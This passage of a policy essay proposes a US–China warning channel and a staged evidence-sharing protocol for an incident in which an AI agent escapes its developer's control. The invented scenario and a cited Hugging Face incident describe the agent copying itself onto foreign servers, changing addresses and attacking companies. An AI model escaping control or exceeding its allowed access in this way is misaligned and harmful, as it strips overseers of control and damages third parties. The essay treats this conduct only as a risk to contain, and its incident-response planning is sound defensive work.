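| The cause, if known, and likely development | How the agent got out, in general terms, and where it may go next |
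| The kind and amount of radioactive material released | The number of copies and the harm they can do |
| Weather and water conditions | The cloud, payment and storage services that the agent is using |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Network addresses, account names and file hashes |
| Protective measures taken or planned | Passwords changed, accounts closed, servers switched off |
| How the release will probably behave over time | How fast the agent makes copies and changes addresses |

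A developer could fill in most of the right-hand column without disclosing weights or transcripts. The convention also lets a state mark information as confidential. It doesn't require a state to say whether someone caused the accident on purpose, or to provide proof, since other countries can measure radiation themselves.

The convention's record is mixed, partly because each state judges for itself whether an accident is serious enough to report. In April 2011, Japan released slightly radioactive water from the Fukushima power station into the sea, and South Korea complained that nobody had told it in advance. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied responsibility and no state reported an accident. A government could keep quiet about an AI incident in the same way if the rules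 don't specify a threshold for reporting. Outsiders would also find it harder to expose the incident, because they have nothing like radiation detectors for AI.

### An illustration in six stages

This example continues the invented case. No government has tried these steps in this order, and the times are rough estimates that assume both sides have prepared.

| Stage | Time needed | What Washington reveals | What becomes more credible | What Beijing could reasonably do |
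|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First message | Under an hour | That an American AI escaped | Very little, unless Beijing hadn't yet noticed anything | Confirm receipt, call in specialists, put off any retaliation for a day |
| 2. Indicators | 1 to 6 hours | Some of the traces it has found | Harmful activity occurred and has reached China | Search its logs and isolate the machines it finds |
| 3. Commitments to records | Minutes | Almost nothing | Nothing yet, but later changes to the records would show | Keep the hashes and send hashes of its own logs |
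| 4. Private matching | A few hours | Entries that are on both sides' lists | It was this AI | Search for the matched accounts elsewhere in China |
| 5. Neutral examination | 2 to 4 weeks | Full records to the examiners, agreed findings to Beijing | No human directed it, and its operators tried to stop it | Give up plans to retaliate, consider larger shutdowns |
| 6. Supervised access to a sample | Several weeks | How the model behaves, and so some of its abilities | This model tends to escape without an order | Check its own models for the same fault, discuss a joint halt |

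In its first message, the US might tell China that an American company lost control of an AI agent on Sunday at 14:00 GMT, that copies are running in Germany, Brazil and China, and that nobody in the US government ordered this. The US would ask China to disconnect the machines on a list that will follow, and to keep them intact.

The list arrives an hour later. Chinese technicians find that two of the accounts on it rented machines in Shanghai, and that unknown software is using those machines to attack other companies. They cut the machines off from the network but leave the power on, because shutting them down would erase any of the agent's instructions still in memory. Beijing may now have a copy of the weights, a risk Washington had to accept when it asked for help.

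Washington should send the commitments with its first message, because any delay gives someone more time to edit the records. They are third in the table because they add nothing to Beijing's confidence at first. Beijing should send hashes of its logs from the Shanghai machines just as quickly, because Washington may later need to believe a Chinese account of what the agent did there.

Private matching then shows that a password and a storage account from the Shanghai machines also appear in the developer's logs. Beijing now has good reason to think the agent came from this developer.

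Beijing still doesn't know whether anyone sent the agent. Suppose it initially saw a 20% chance that nobody had, and that getting a warning before it had noticed anything doubled the odds, raising the chance to 33%. The next three stages would leave that figure about the same, because an agent on a spying mission would produce the same matches. If the neutral examiners' findings are four times more likely when nobody sent the agent, the chance rises to 67%. If tests on the sample double the odds again, it reaches 80%. These ratios are invented, but with any plausible ones, Beijing would be almost certain within six hours that it had hostile software on its servers, but would wait weeks for good evidence about who, if anyone, was behind it.

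Washington wouldn't have to complete every stage. If Beijing isolated the copies after stage 2 and didn't suspect an attack, Washington would have little reason to show anyone the transcripts. If Beijing was preparing to retaliate, Washington might send in the examiners on the first day while the other stages continued.

### Speed against proof

If 20 copies of the AI were running in China and their number doubled every 12 hours, there would be about 28 after six hours and 1,280 after three days. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident took four weeks from agreement to publication. In that time, the copies would probably have used up all the hardware they could get. A government that waited for a neutral examination before isolating anything would therefore act far too late.

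Some incidents would unfold even faster. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a warning from American and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps inform official talks. They wrote that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Even the first message might arrive too late, so the experts also want limits that apply before any incident. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, their proposals include putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over major cyberattacks, and creating a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

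The longest delay may come before the first message. A week after the Hugging Face break-in ended, OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. Even if a channel between Washington and Beijing had existed in July, the US government would have had nothing to send during the attack. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, questioned whether governments would use the proposed system effectively. Lim and Kok also noted that the system left out private companies, although companies would usually be the first to know. Developers should therefore be required to tell their own government quickly, and that government needs someone who can act on the report at night.

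### Actions that are safe even if the report is false

Beijing doesn't have to believe the whole report before it acts. It can start with steps that would do little harm if Washington were lying:

- **Isolating listed servers.** Once technicians have checked that a machine isn't doing anything vital, they save a copy of its disk and memory, then disconnect it. If the report turns out to be false, they reconnect it.
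- **Freezing accounts that rent computing power.** The provider can keep the customer's data and restore access within minutes.
- **Changing passwords and fixing known software flaws.** These steps are worth taking even if no AI has escaped.
- **Delaying retaliation.** Beijing can wait a day before it responds to an attack, while strengthening its defences. This would be less safe if an attacker needed only that day to do serious damage.

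Wiping a server is riskier because it destroys evidence, and shutting down a whole data centre would hurt thousands of customers. Chinese technicians should also use their own search software rather than Washington's.

The two governments could agree that any block based on a warning would end after 48 hours unless the government that sent the warning provided further evidence. A false report would then do limited damage, and a government with a real emergency would have a reason to move on to the next stage. The blocks would need to continue past 48 hours if Chinese technicians had found hostile activity themselves.

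### What to settle before an incident

The two sides need to agree on a form for warnings, when to send one, and what the recipient should do. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they lack shared criteria for reporting an incident and a shared idea of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. A simple rule might require a warning whenever a developer has been unable to stop an agent for an hour and the agent has reached a computer in another country. The form should be available in both languages, with separate boxes for what the sender knows and what it suspects.

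Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that named contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thought that because both sides are vulnerable, they could build such a mechanism without trusting each other first. That is true of the first stages, but the later ones require more trust, or at least agreement on who will examine the evidence.

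Each government could propose ten people from third countries as examiners and strike names off the other's list. Those who remained would need security checks, a contract on what they may publish, and permission to travel at short notice.

**Test programs.** The two sides should approve the software for private matching and for any tests on a sealed computer. Approval could take weeks even without a crisis. Setting up a secure room would take longer, so it makes sense to set up the form and the matching program first.

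Officials also need legal authority to share evidence. A US official who sent Beijing a transcript might need permission from the developer and from the agencies that protect classified information. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies or courts without approval. Two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 more AI technologies, partly because of the risk that AI could escape control, according to EconoTimes. The ministries said the controls would still allow normal international exchange, but a company might not know whether that covered a sample sent in an emergency. Each government could issue a standing licence for the first four stages and name the official who may approve the other two.

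In drills, engineers could place a harmless program on rented servers in both countries, send its hash through the channel, and measure how long the other side takes to find and isolate the program. Some drills should include a wrong address or a false report, so that officials practise checking before they act. The players in RAND's exercise wanted a back channel with Beijing before any crisis. Monthly tests would show whether anyone answers, but not whether a leader would let them answer during a real dispute.

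According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow this down. Indicators from old, closed incidents would be a good first exchange because both sides could practise with real data at little risk.

### The case against building it

A warning channel could help a rival. Beijing would learn from every drill how quickly American technicians find an intruder, and from every real warning what American models can do. If a warning led Chinese technicians to a server with a copy of the weights, China might gain more from the incident than it lost. Washington can limit what Beijing learns by using invented traces in drills and stopping real warnings at an early stage. It can do much less to protect the weights, but the copies would be in China with or without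 a warning, and Chinese technicians might find them anyway.

The channel could also make lying easier. A government planning a cyberattack could use it to call the attack an accident, and a rival that trusted the channel might believe it. This seems the most serious objection, because a covert operator could time a message to look honest and produce authentic transcripts of a staged incident. The stages limit what the lie could achieve. A false first message would gain the attacker a day's delay at most, and handing over working indicators would help the victim end the attack. To gain more, the attacker would have to deceive the examiners. Governments can already lie by telephone without providing any of this evidence.

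Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. A channel for warnings gives neither government any power over the other's companies, and either can ignore a request. Shared examiners and secure rooms come closer to the governance Kratsios opposes, so Washington might accept the early stages and reject the later ones. It could still ask China to shut down servers, but it would have much weaker evidence in its defense if China accused it of an attack.

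The channel may never be used, or China may not answer, which the events of 1999 and 2023 make a real possibility. A government that relied on the channel might also neglect its other ways of reaching Beijing. But a few duty officers, a form and regular drills would be cheap. Among the scenarios Apollo Research found that had a dollar estimate, the least damaging would cost about $30 billion. If the channel cost $10 million a year, it would pay for itself if it prevented one such disaster every 3,000 years.
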